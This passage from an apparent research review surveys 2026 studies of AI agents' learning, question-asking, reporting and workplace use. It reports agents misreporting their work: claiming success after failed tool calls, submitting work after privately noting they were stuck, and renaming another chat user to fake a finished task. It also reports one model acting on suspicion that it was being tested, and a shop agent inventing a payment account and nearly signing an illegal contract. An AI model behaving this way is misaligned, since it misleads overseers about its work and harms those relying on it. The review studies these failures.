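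*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in six kinds of work, including programming, sales forecasting and tracking disease outbreaks. In one of them, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it needs, so it helps to remember how the database works. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format. Experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that earlier problems helped with later ones.

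Each system does the work once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. Asawa and colleagues then calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If an agent saves 40% of its queries without experience and 55% with it, and the maximum is 100%, it has improved by 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, a gain of 25%. The best system's average gain over the six kinds of work was 25.4%.

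| Form of memory | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the window | 20.1% | 25.4% | 6.2% |
| Searchable notes (Mem0) | 20.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Coding agent that summarises its history (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6% | 23.9% | not tested |
| Playbook (Agentic Context Engineering) | 8.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Notes the model rewrites as it works | 7.8% | 18.2% | 9.4% |

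Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than special memory systems, but their evidence is mixed. The playbook cost the most of any system ($62.80 per run, against $18.40 for GPT-5.4 with its full history) and produced less than half the gain. Mem0, however, matched the full history at the same cost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes than with its full history. The margins of error also range from 2.5 to 9 points either way. Each stream had only tens of problems, far less than a year's work, so keeping the full history was practical.

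Gains also varied widely between kinds of work. Claude Code gained 65% in sales forecasting and 44% on the database, while the best system overall gained very little in programming, poker or the disease studies.

*EdgeBench* (2026) also found gains from experience, using a different control. An agent that keeps working on one problem may succeed only because it has had more tries, so the study gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. The agent scored 43.0 when it could build on its earlier work and 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best.

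*Is this machine playing?* (2026) tested whether agents learn without an assigned task. Thirteen agents spent 30 hours exploring a simulated island and writing memory files. Researchers then set them goals and compared them with 13 identical agents whose files had none of that experience. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the newcomers. The groups were small, but only the files differed, so agents can benefit from experience through their notes alone.

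Two other large gains need more caution. In *Synergy* (2026), one model's score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.8% to 83.0%, and another's from 63.0% to 82.6%, as experience built up over several epochs. An epoch usually means a pass through the same set of problems. If it does here, some of the rise may come from remembering earlier attempts at the same problems, which would help little with new ones.

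Gains look smaller in work that resembles a professional job. *Continual Learning Exam* gives agents linked assignments with five levels, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. Across 17 combinations of model and scaffold, feedback and the chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Some of the 5.3-point gain may come from correcting current work rather than learning for later work, since an agent can fix a deck after a manager's comments without making the next one better.

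### A year of running a vending machine

A long simulation can show whether an agent starts to fail when its history outgrows its memory. In the original version of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. It sees only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save anything else in a scratchpad and two databases.

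Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. One person who tried the job for five hours without preparation ended with $844. But Sonnet's results varied greatly. Its worst run finished below the starting $500, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, it treated orders as delivered when they hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

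Every model had runs that went wrong like this. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between the breakdowns and the moment the context window filled up, so a full window probably didn't cause them. Memory may still have contributed, because forgotten orders were among the failures, and an agent can forget an order long after its window first fills. But the agents had somewhere to write orders down. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never read it back, so at least in that case the problem was recall rather than storage.

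Newer models rarely seem to have this trouble. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average bank balance of $15,515. Andon Labs finds that the best models keep working at a steady rate all year and get good prices from suppliers.

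A newer model doesn't always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 made by its predecessor, Opus 5, while GPT-6 Sol made $14,428. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. The model remembered the original paper from its training and kept suspecting a test, so it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices, though its suspicion may not have been the reason.

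Agents that work steadily can still manage a business badly. *AutoVend* (2026) put agents in charge of 20 machines with a shared warehouse, and four of the five agents did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for restocking. None of these simulations includes a run of the same agent without its memory, so they show how well agents keep a business going but not how much they learn from running it.

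### How people learn the same task

People and agents seem to learn unfamiliar games differently. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared college students with agents on several games whose rules the players had to discover, with between 21 and 30 students playing each game. After a worse round, people set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. People also varied their moves more, while agents tended to repeat a strategy that worked fairly well. Some of the difference could be luck, because a player who varies more will have more very good rounds and more bad ones.

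The best student did better than the agents when a game required finding a new strategy. An agent running Opus 5.5 did better than that student in two games, where long sequences of moves or exact calculation matter more. The best of more than twenty people is a hard standard, and an employer would usually compare an agent with an ordinary applicant.

Agents also stop improving sooner than people in programming contests that last for days. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared agents with past contestants on open-ended problems, where there is always a better solution to find. The agents improved quickly and then levelled off, while people kept improving for days. In one contest, the ten best people eventually overtook both agents. The researchers argue that people improved too fast to have been relying on independent attempts alone, so they must have been learning from feedback.

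This pattern is what we would expect from Patel's argument about editors, but contest problems and games are quite different from office work, and top contestants are exceptional learners. None of these studies compared a person with an agent over the same month of office work.

### Changing the model's weights

A leading model's weights stay fixed after its release, so praising the model in a chat doesn't change them, as Transformer explains. If every conversation changed the model, hostile users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget some of its original training.

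Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. They have tried to prevent it by mixing old examples into the new training, by limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills, and by adding new parts to the model for new skills. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Nested Learning, a newer approach from Google in which parts of a model change at different speeds. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones hold lasting patterns, and the deepest hardly change. Google's prototype, Hope, beat a standard model on tests of language and common-sense reasoning. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, says these results don't solve forgetting.

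Nvidia has published a method that updates a model's weights as it processes text, by training it to predict that text. S&P Global thinks this may be a more promising route to continual learning than relying on the context window alone. Such research shows that models can change during use, but a firm would also need evidence that a month of changes made a model better at the job.

Some companies already sell a slower form of learning on the job. Datawizz (2026) offers a service that turns a customer-support agent's record into training data. If an employee edits a suggested reply, the service treats the edited version as the better one, and it counts a reopened support ticket as a failure. It tests each new version of the model before releasing it. This resembles the regular retraining that Kokotajlo expects to come before real learning on the job. Datawizz's announcement gives no results,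 and it lists noisy feedback and adjusting too much to recent work among the known dangers.

As of mid-November 2026, no leading AI laboratory appears to have claimed that a generally available model keeps updating its weights as it works. The reason may be partly commercial. Goodhart points out that firms trust fixed models because what worked yesterday should work today, and a model that changes in use would also make safety tests done before release less reliable.

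### Storage, retrieval or the wrong lesson

When an agent fails to improve, it may have lost the experience, failed to find it, or learned the wrong thing from it. The systems in *Continual Learning Bench* that kept their full history help separate these causes, because everything they had seen was normally still in the context window and they didn't have to search for it. The best of them still achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Some of the rest may be unattainable, since the maximum is a perfect score and no person took the test. Failed retrieval also remains a possible cause, because a model can overlook something in a long window.

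The disease studies give clearer evidence that agents learn the wrong lessons from experience. Experts had confirmed that an agent could learn the underlying pattern, but no system did. Asawa and colleagues say coincidences in the data seemed to mislead the systems.

They also measured gains on the first problem after each change in conditions, when an agent has only older experience to use, separately from gains on the problems that followed. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on those first problems. It had learned to handle the current conditions but had learned little that carried over to new ones. Ruth's memo for a different client required that kind of carry-over.

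Outdated experience can make an agent worse than a beginner. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed agents' tools without announcing it. Suppose the billing system that Ruth uses started expecting the month before the day. A new agent would read the current instructions and mostly get it right. In the experiments, experienced agents failed most tasks because they copied the call that had worked before, even when the tool's description showed the change. They then reported success. More experience made the problem worse, and it occurred with every form of memory tested. Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Before the change, the same experience had helped by filling gaps in the documentation.

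These agents had stored the old call and could easily find it, but they couldn't tell when to stop trusting it. One partial remedy, recommended in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), is to save the record of a failed attempt along with the lesson, so that the agent can check where the lesson came from before using it again.

Agents can sometimes learn a general habit from experience. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), an agent had to prepare a class presentation that needed a fact about the number 42, some learning resources and an example of a word in use. Without memory, it made one broad search and found a tool for only one of the three parts. With memories of past successes and failures, it searched for each part separately and found tools for all three. Memories of either successes or failures improved its answers, and having both worked best.

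Fu and colleagues offer the clearest comparison between an agent working out its own lessons and using lessons it is given. They tested GPT-4o as a corporate intern on hard tasks. Learning from its own repeated attempts raised its average score by 0.04, while hints written by people raised it from 0.24 to 0.83, about fifteen times as much. GPT-4o is an old model, and the hints simplified the planning, so they may have supplied part of the answer as well as a lesson. Even so, the agent was much better at using good advice than at producing it.

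The experiments therefore support only part of the continual-learning diagnosis. Storage is the smallest problem once an agent has files, however the model scores on a memory test without them. Retrieval still fails often enough to matter, especially when an agent doesn't check its files. Agents are weakest at working out what to learn from an experience and when the lesson applies. Updating the model's weights wouldn't necessarily fix that, because a model can learn a false lesson in its weights as easily as it can write one in a file, and the file is easier to correct.

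## Can agents ask, report and coordinate well enough?

If Ruth had guessed wrong about what her manager meant by a renewal, she could have done everything else perfectly and still sent a useless deck. Communication is therefore a serious candidate for the missing capability that most limits agents. A remote worker has to find out what people want, report truthfully what she did, and coordinate with others whose work depends on hers. Experiments show that agents fail many tasks they could otherwise do because they don't ask for a missing fact, or ask too late. There is less evidence about reporting and coordination.

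### What a missing detail costs

Researchers measure the value of asking by giving an agent the same task three ways: with a full brief, with important information removed, and with that information removed but someone available to answer questions. The drop from the first result to the second shows how much the information matters. The third result shows how much of that loss the agent can recover by asking.

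In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions. One question asks about "quick pit stops" without defining quick. Another asks about schools in northern California but names southern ones. Agents usually come across the gaps only after they start exploring the code or the database. They can question a language model playing a colleague, which supplies the missing fact if the question is about a planted gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

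*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed only one or two details from each task. The last two rows of the table come from its tests on tasks that require an agent to choose and use software tools. Each figure is the share of tasks a model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks and model | Full brief | Details missing | Details missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 5% or less | 39% |
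| Database questions, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 5% or less | 17% |
| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 5% or less | 9% |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 5% or less | 1% |
| Tool use with one detail missing, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 74% |
| Tool use with two details missing, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 81% |

When two details were missing, Opus 4.5 recovered about two thirds of what it had lost. Opus 4.6 recovered about 40% on the database questions and at most 14% in programming.

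Part of these gaps comes from how the researchers chose their tasks. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, and Pu and colleagues started from tasks that three leading models, including Opus 4.5, had already passed. The results therefore show how agents cope when a brief lacks something important, but not how often that happens with real briefs.

The number of gaps also matters a lot, because an agent has to fill all of them to pass. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database questions. If it had an independent 61% chance of asking about each gap, it would cover all four gaps in a typical question 14% of the time, and would have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to its actual score of 39%. With only one gap per question, it would have a 94% chance of asking about it at least once in three attempts.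 A moderate weakness at asking can therefore make an agent fail most projects with several gaps, as in Kremer's O-ring model. This calculation doesn't fit GPT-5.4, which passed far more often than its 23% would imply, so it must have asked much more on some questions than on others.

The results may be out of date. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 28% across both kinds of task, and the leaderboard had no scores for models as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

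### Asking too late

A good question may help little if the agent asks it after building the wrong thing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters. To measure the effect of delay, they stopped agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information at fixed points in the work.

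When the brief didn't make clear what the agent should produce, the success rate on tool-use tasks was 40%. Supplying the missing information a tenth of the way through the task raised the rate to 78%, close to the 80% that agents reached with a full brief. Supplying it halfway through raised the rate to only 44%. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, probably because agents could find some of it by exploring. Late information about rules still helped in programming, where the success rate was 68% when it came nine tenths of the way through, compared with 56% without it. Some of these averages cover very few tasks, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

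In a separate experiment, agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Sonnet's came 50% of the way through, when an answer about what to produce would have helped little.

### Do agents fail to notice, or fail to ask?

Agents might communicate badly, or they might communicate well but not notice when something is missing. Training them to write clearer messages wouldn't fix the second problem, which would be a failure of judgment.

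Older coding agents could ask useful questions when required to. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 500 programming problems as vague summaries. One model, Qwen 3 Coder, never asked a question when asking was optional, even when it was told that questions were critical to success. When required to ask, it got more information out of the simulated user than any other model. Claude Sonnet 4, also required to ask, reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full problem descriptions.

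Vague wording makes missing information harder to notice. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the detail could make the omission more obvious. The word "renewals" in the message from Ruth's manager has the same problem, because it seems specific enough until someone tries to count the renewals.

But failing to notice gaps can't be the whole explanation. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in the scaffolds that companies sell. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex passed only 7% of the tasks with its normal settings. With a new tool for asking and an instruction that it must ask or fail, it passed 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. A model that couldn't recognise the gaps could hardly have improved by that amount, so much of its silence must have been habit.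 Some scaffolds also discourage questions once the agent has started building. The same tool and instruction helped Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code much less, and its best score under any instructions was 15%.

Sometimes an agent notices a problem but doesn't report it. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort thousands of failed attempts by type. In 45% of the failures of one type, Opus 4.6 wrote in its private reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway.

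In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh and colleagues conclude: "Asking well is not the problem. Knowing when to ask is." That goes a little too far. In their original tests, only 26% to 57% of the agents' questions were about a planted gap. Some of the others may have been sensible questions that the simulated colleague had no answer for, but a real manager would still have had to read them. The researchers therefore score asking with a measure that penalises both silence and pestering:

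Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that are about a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps it asks about. An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and finds four of five gaps has 8% precision and 80% recall, and scores 14.5%.

Every task in this test has gaps, so telling an agent that it must ask is always good advice. In ordinary work, the same instruction could make the agent a nuisance. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete briefs and strongly encouraged questions, Llama 3.1 asked questions on 93% of the complete briefs. Claude Sonnet 4 did so on only 3%, and failed to ask on 18% of the incomplete ones. So by 2025 one model could often tell complete briefs from incomplete ones with some prompting, although the incomplete briefs were so much vaguer that the difference should have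 been easy to see.

Training can also improve how agents ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model on 120 tasks of one kind, rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The model asked better questions and passed more of the 30 held-out tasks than it had before training. Training on database questions also improved its questions in programming, and vice versa. This is encouraging, but 30 tasks is a small test, and the model questioned a simulated colleague about gaps deliberately planted in the tasks.

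On balance, the evidence suggests that agents struggle more with deciding when to ask than with language. Trinh and colleagues go further and call this judgment the binding constraint. That is true of their tasks, because they chose ones that models could do once they had the missing facts. Knowing when to ask is also a different ability from taste, since an agent could learn to ask what "renewal" means and still leave the main finding too late in a presentation, on slide nine.

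### Reporting what was done

Managers use a worker's report to decide what to check. If an agent always claims success, they have to check everything. Based on GDPval's figures, reliable reports of failure would save an expert more time than flawless work would.

Agents sometimes give a false picture of their work. In *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an agent in a simulated company couldn't find the person it was supposed to question on the office chat, so it gave another user that person's name and carried on. In earlier examples, agents reported success after copying an outdated tool call, and models promised office files that they never supplied. Trinh and colleagues also found that Codex often submitted code despite visible errors, though submitting bad code isn't the same as saying it works.

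The causes probably differ. An agent may report that its files are fine because it hasn't checked them, and better self-checking would help with that. But self-checking alone wouldn't make an agent disclose that it had renamed a user in place of a task it couldn't do. Opus 4.6 privately acknowledged that it was stuck, which is the clearest sign that an agent can have the information for an honest report and not pass it on.

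None of these tests measures how often an agent's final message is false, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Measuring the rate would be fairly easy in a simulated company, where software already checks which parts of each task the agent completed. Researchers would only have to compare those results with what the agent claimed.

### Working with colleagues

TheAgentCompany is also one of the few tests in which agents must deal with coworkers. It simulates a small software firm with a code repository, a shared drive, a project tracker and a chat program, and a language model plays the coworkers. The best agent in its published results, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30% of the 175 tasks. Most models did badly on tasks that required the chat program, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a lack of communication skills.

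In one task, an agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex told it to talk to Chen Xinyi, but the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. Because the agent asked a good question and got a clear answer, its failure looks at least as much like losing track of the goal as like the lack of social skills to which Xu and colleagues attribute it. The low scores on chat tasks are ambiguous too, since some administrative and financial tasks also required agents to fill in spreadsheets or read scanned images.

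Agents can also fail to coordinate. A single agent using GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks, while a team of agents using the same model completed 4%. The team's lead agent delegated web browsing to a specialist agent, which often ran out of steps. When the lead agent delegated the work again, the specialist often failed to continue from where it had stopped. The two systems differed in other ways, so teamwork may not explain the whole gap.

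These models are old, and newer results are mixed. Pu and colleagues tested models from around the end of 2025 on 33 of the company's tasks that use the shared drive, and only seven were ever fully completed. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports much more progress on another test of office tasks. In March 2024, GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks and did something harmful by mistake, such as emailing the wrong person, on 26%. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 89%, with harmful mistakes on 2.5%. At that rate, an agent doing 40 such tasks a day would make about one harmful mistake a day.

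Real coworkers would probably be harder to deal with than simulated ones, which don't go on holiday or get annoyed by repeated questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. Real coworkers may resent an agent's requests, as Brockman reported from OpenAI.

### What a fixed brief leaves out

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval use fixed briefs, so they show almost nothing about how well agents ask, report and coordinate. Even TheAgentCompany aims to write instructions clear enough that a person wouldn't need to ask for clarification. An agent could therefore do very well on all three and still fail when a manager sends it a vague message.

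The Remote Labor Index could help fill this gap in the evidence. If it restored the original wording of the briefs it had clarified, and let agents ask for the same clarifications, it could measure how many freelance projects an agent fails because it doesn't ask.

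## What firms that use agents report

Firms give agents briefs as loose as the one Ruth got, and their staff step in when the work goes wrong. Company records should therefore show what agents still need from people. Most of the published records come from software and AI research, where people still guide agents through long tasks, review their work and decide what is worth doing. The records contain much less information about why agents need this help.

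### Research inside OpenAI and Anthropic

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Agents seem to have replaced human work in at least one area. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix failing experiments, a job that staff say agents do very well. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions so that it could improve other systems.

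Agents still get a lot of help on longer tasks. Over six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If that was also true in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks, they completed fewer than 18% without help.

OpenAI doesn't say what the interventions were. A researcher may have stepped in because the agent communicated badly and didn't ask for a fact it needed, or because it didn't check its work and left a bug. She may also have changed her mind about what she wanted, which wouldn't be the agent's fault. An AI classifier counted the interventions, and the count doesn't show how many of the tasks would have succeeded without them.

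People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a model. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of the text agents produce there. This is weak evidence that agents plan badly, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while building it takes thousands of lines of code.

Anthropic rates its own research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. Claude at least "collaborated" in more than 90% of the work, so in more than 64% it did large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, full autonomy would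 require Claude to find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it with no person involved.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. Because the index counts work that crosses a threshold between levels, a modest improvement across many tasks could also produce a large jump in the index.

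METR (2026) found that Anthropic's earlier survey of how its staff use models was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Work records avoid some of these problems, but Anthropic and OpenAI are still rating products they sell.

The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic sees research taste and judgment, the ability to choose which problems matter and recognise a dead end, as people's remaining advantage. It also reports that the best model chose a better next step in a research session than the person did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. These claims are compatible because choosing a next step comes after choosing the problem.

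### Where faster coding gets stuck

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by pull requests, the sets of code changes that programmers submit for review. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

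By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, they adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. The typical pull request also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

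The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests with a human comment therefore grew by a factor of about

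3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.7

which is only slightly more than the growth in reviewers. Each reviewer was doing about as much detailed reviewing as before, and most of the extra code got an approval without comment or an AI review.

This bottleneck reflects a missing capability only if the code needed the human review it lost. Pull requests that undo earlier changes didn't become a larger share of the total, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature after an AI-written change. If AI review was good enough for much of this code, the company had been keeping some human review out of habit. But these measures don't capture outages or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain, so agents' poor self-checking may still be doing unnoticed damage.

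The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint inside Anthropic too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in public AI projects reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few heavy users may account for it.

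In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

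| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with the same kind of weak-link formula that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. In a simplified version with two equally weighted inputs, where 1 is the level before AI, that gives

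releases = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code and people do no more reviewing and deciding than before, releases rise by 21%. Unlimited code would raise them by only 26%, but doubling both the code and the human reviewing and deciding would double releases.

The formula fits the pattern, but that doesn't prove that human review causes the pattern. Releases may also contain more than they used to, in which case a 30% increase in releases understates the gain. Neither this study nor the one by He and colleagues shows how many programmers a firm could do without, because both measure what people produce with AI's help.

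Demand can also limit the gains. More new apps appeared in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. If people haven't found them, agents that write better code won't help much.

### An agent in charge of a shop

Project Vend had real customers, unlike the simulated shops. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, took requests on Slack and kept notes, while people restocked the shelves.

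Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer worked there. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, much as many of the agents in the learning experiments could state a lesson without acting on it.

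Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop ran on newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

| Fault in the first phase | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted prices without research, sometimes below cost | Told Claudius to check prices and delivery times, and always showed it what the stock had cost | Prices were higher and delivery estimates more realistic |
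| Gave discounts and free items to people who pushed for them | Added a second agent as chief executive, and wrote firmer instructions | Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled |
| Had trouble with memory and learning | Added a customer database and reminders | Anthropic reports no separate result |

Anthropic lists the required checks among its most effective changes. People had worked out that the checks were needed and written them into the agent's instructions, much as human hints had helped GPT-4o in the simulated internship. The chief executive agent was less useful, probably because it ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. An agent that designed merchandise was more successful, partly because its job was clearly separate, according to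 Anthropic.

The improvement can't be clearly attributed to any one fix, because the models, tools and instructions all changed, and Anthropic's staff had grown tired of haggling.

Claudius still had poor judgment about whom to believe and what to agree to. It was ready to sign a contract fixing January's onion price, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee stepped in. When someone reported shoplifting, it offered them a security job at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee was the new chief executive.

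Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them act more like a friend than a business. A better memory wouldn't fix that. But many of the agent's customers were trying to trick it, and most bookkeepers don't face that every day.

### Cost, security, law and habit

A firm may keep work from agents for reasons largely unrelated to their abilities, such as cost. Cost doesn't seem to be a major obstacle in software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, Claude Code cost $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request, not counting the time people spent on it. Dataconomy reports that businesses using Claude care more about what it can do than about its price, but businesses that found it too expensive wouldn't be in that data.

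Security rules can limit even a capable agent. Anthropic didn't let Claudius, its shopkeeping agent, pay for anything, so a person had to approve every purchase. A more capable agent would have faced the same rule. Once an agent has access, security may interfere very little. According to Raj, a monitor checks every action by Anthropic's research and engineering agents before it runs, and in August it blocked only about one in 47,000 actions.

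The law is a separate obstacle when it requires a person to sign or take responsibility, as with an audit. The onion contract was the agent's mistake, because a competent human shopkeeper would also have had to refuse it.

Users' habits are the hardest factor to separate from the agents' ability. In the study by He and colleagues, developers' output rose about 12% when they first used AI and took about nine months to double, although the company didn't limit their use of the tools. The developers may have been learning how to work with agents, but Anthropic also released better models during those months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. When they tested a made-up release date in a month with no new model, it appeared to matter as much as the real dates.

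Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. The difference may arise because agents lack information about the unwritten history of old code, or because they work better with newer technology.

Surveys of firms can also leave it unclear which obstacle a manager means. Dataconomy names the need for well-organised contextual data as an obstacle to more complex uses of agents. A manager who gives that answer might mean that the security department hasn't approved access, that tidying the files costs too much, or that the agent can't work out how the business operates from messy files. Surveys would be more useful if they asked which tasks a firm would still not give to an agent that was free, secure and legally approved.

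### Work that never reaches an agent

Anthropic's engineers said in interviews that they tend to give Claude work that is easy to check, low-stakes or boring. They do most tasks that involve design or taste themselves, and sometimes keep a task because they enjoy it. Records of Claude's work will therefore contain few failures of taste, even if its taste is poor.

A firm's failure records leave out the tasks it never gives its agent, so they can make the wrong weakness look most important. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks and keeps 40 from its agent because they depend on a client's history. The agent fails ten of the other 60, eight of them because it misread the brief. The firm's records will show misread briefs as the main problem and no memory failures. Yet fixing the misreadings would save at most eight tasks, while a better memory might let the firm hand over many of the 40.

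Usage data can miss failures that users have learned to avoid, and data entry may be an example. The agents in UpBench did badly at it, probably because they couldn't open images, but Anthropic's January 2026 report on how people use Claude finds Claude proficient at large parts of a data-entry worker's job. Different models and tools may explain part of the gap, but users also learn what to send. Someone who knows that an agent can't read a scanned form will type it in herself, so the failure never appears in the data.

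People also hand over different tasks as agents improve. The engineers described starting with simple tasks and moving on to harder ones as they came to trust Claude. An agent's success rate at a firm could therefore stay flat for a year while the agent got much better, because its users kept giving it harder work.

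## How much work each fix would unlock

Researchers can use an experiment to measure how much more work a firm would hand over if its agent had an ability it now lacks, which company records can't show. They would supply the ability from outside, keep everything else the same and count the extra jobs the agent completes. Few experiments on paid work come close to this design. In the best one, human experts pointed out an agent's mistakes, and the share of simple jobs it completed rose by 11 to 14 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from the agent simply trying again.

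### A second agent as critic

The Center for AI Safety tried to add self-checking in its 2026 tests on the Remote Labor Index. It had noticed that agents overrated their own work, so it used what it calls a worker-critic loop. One agent does the project, then a separate agent opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent revises its work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out.

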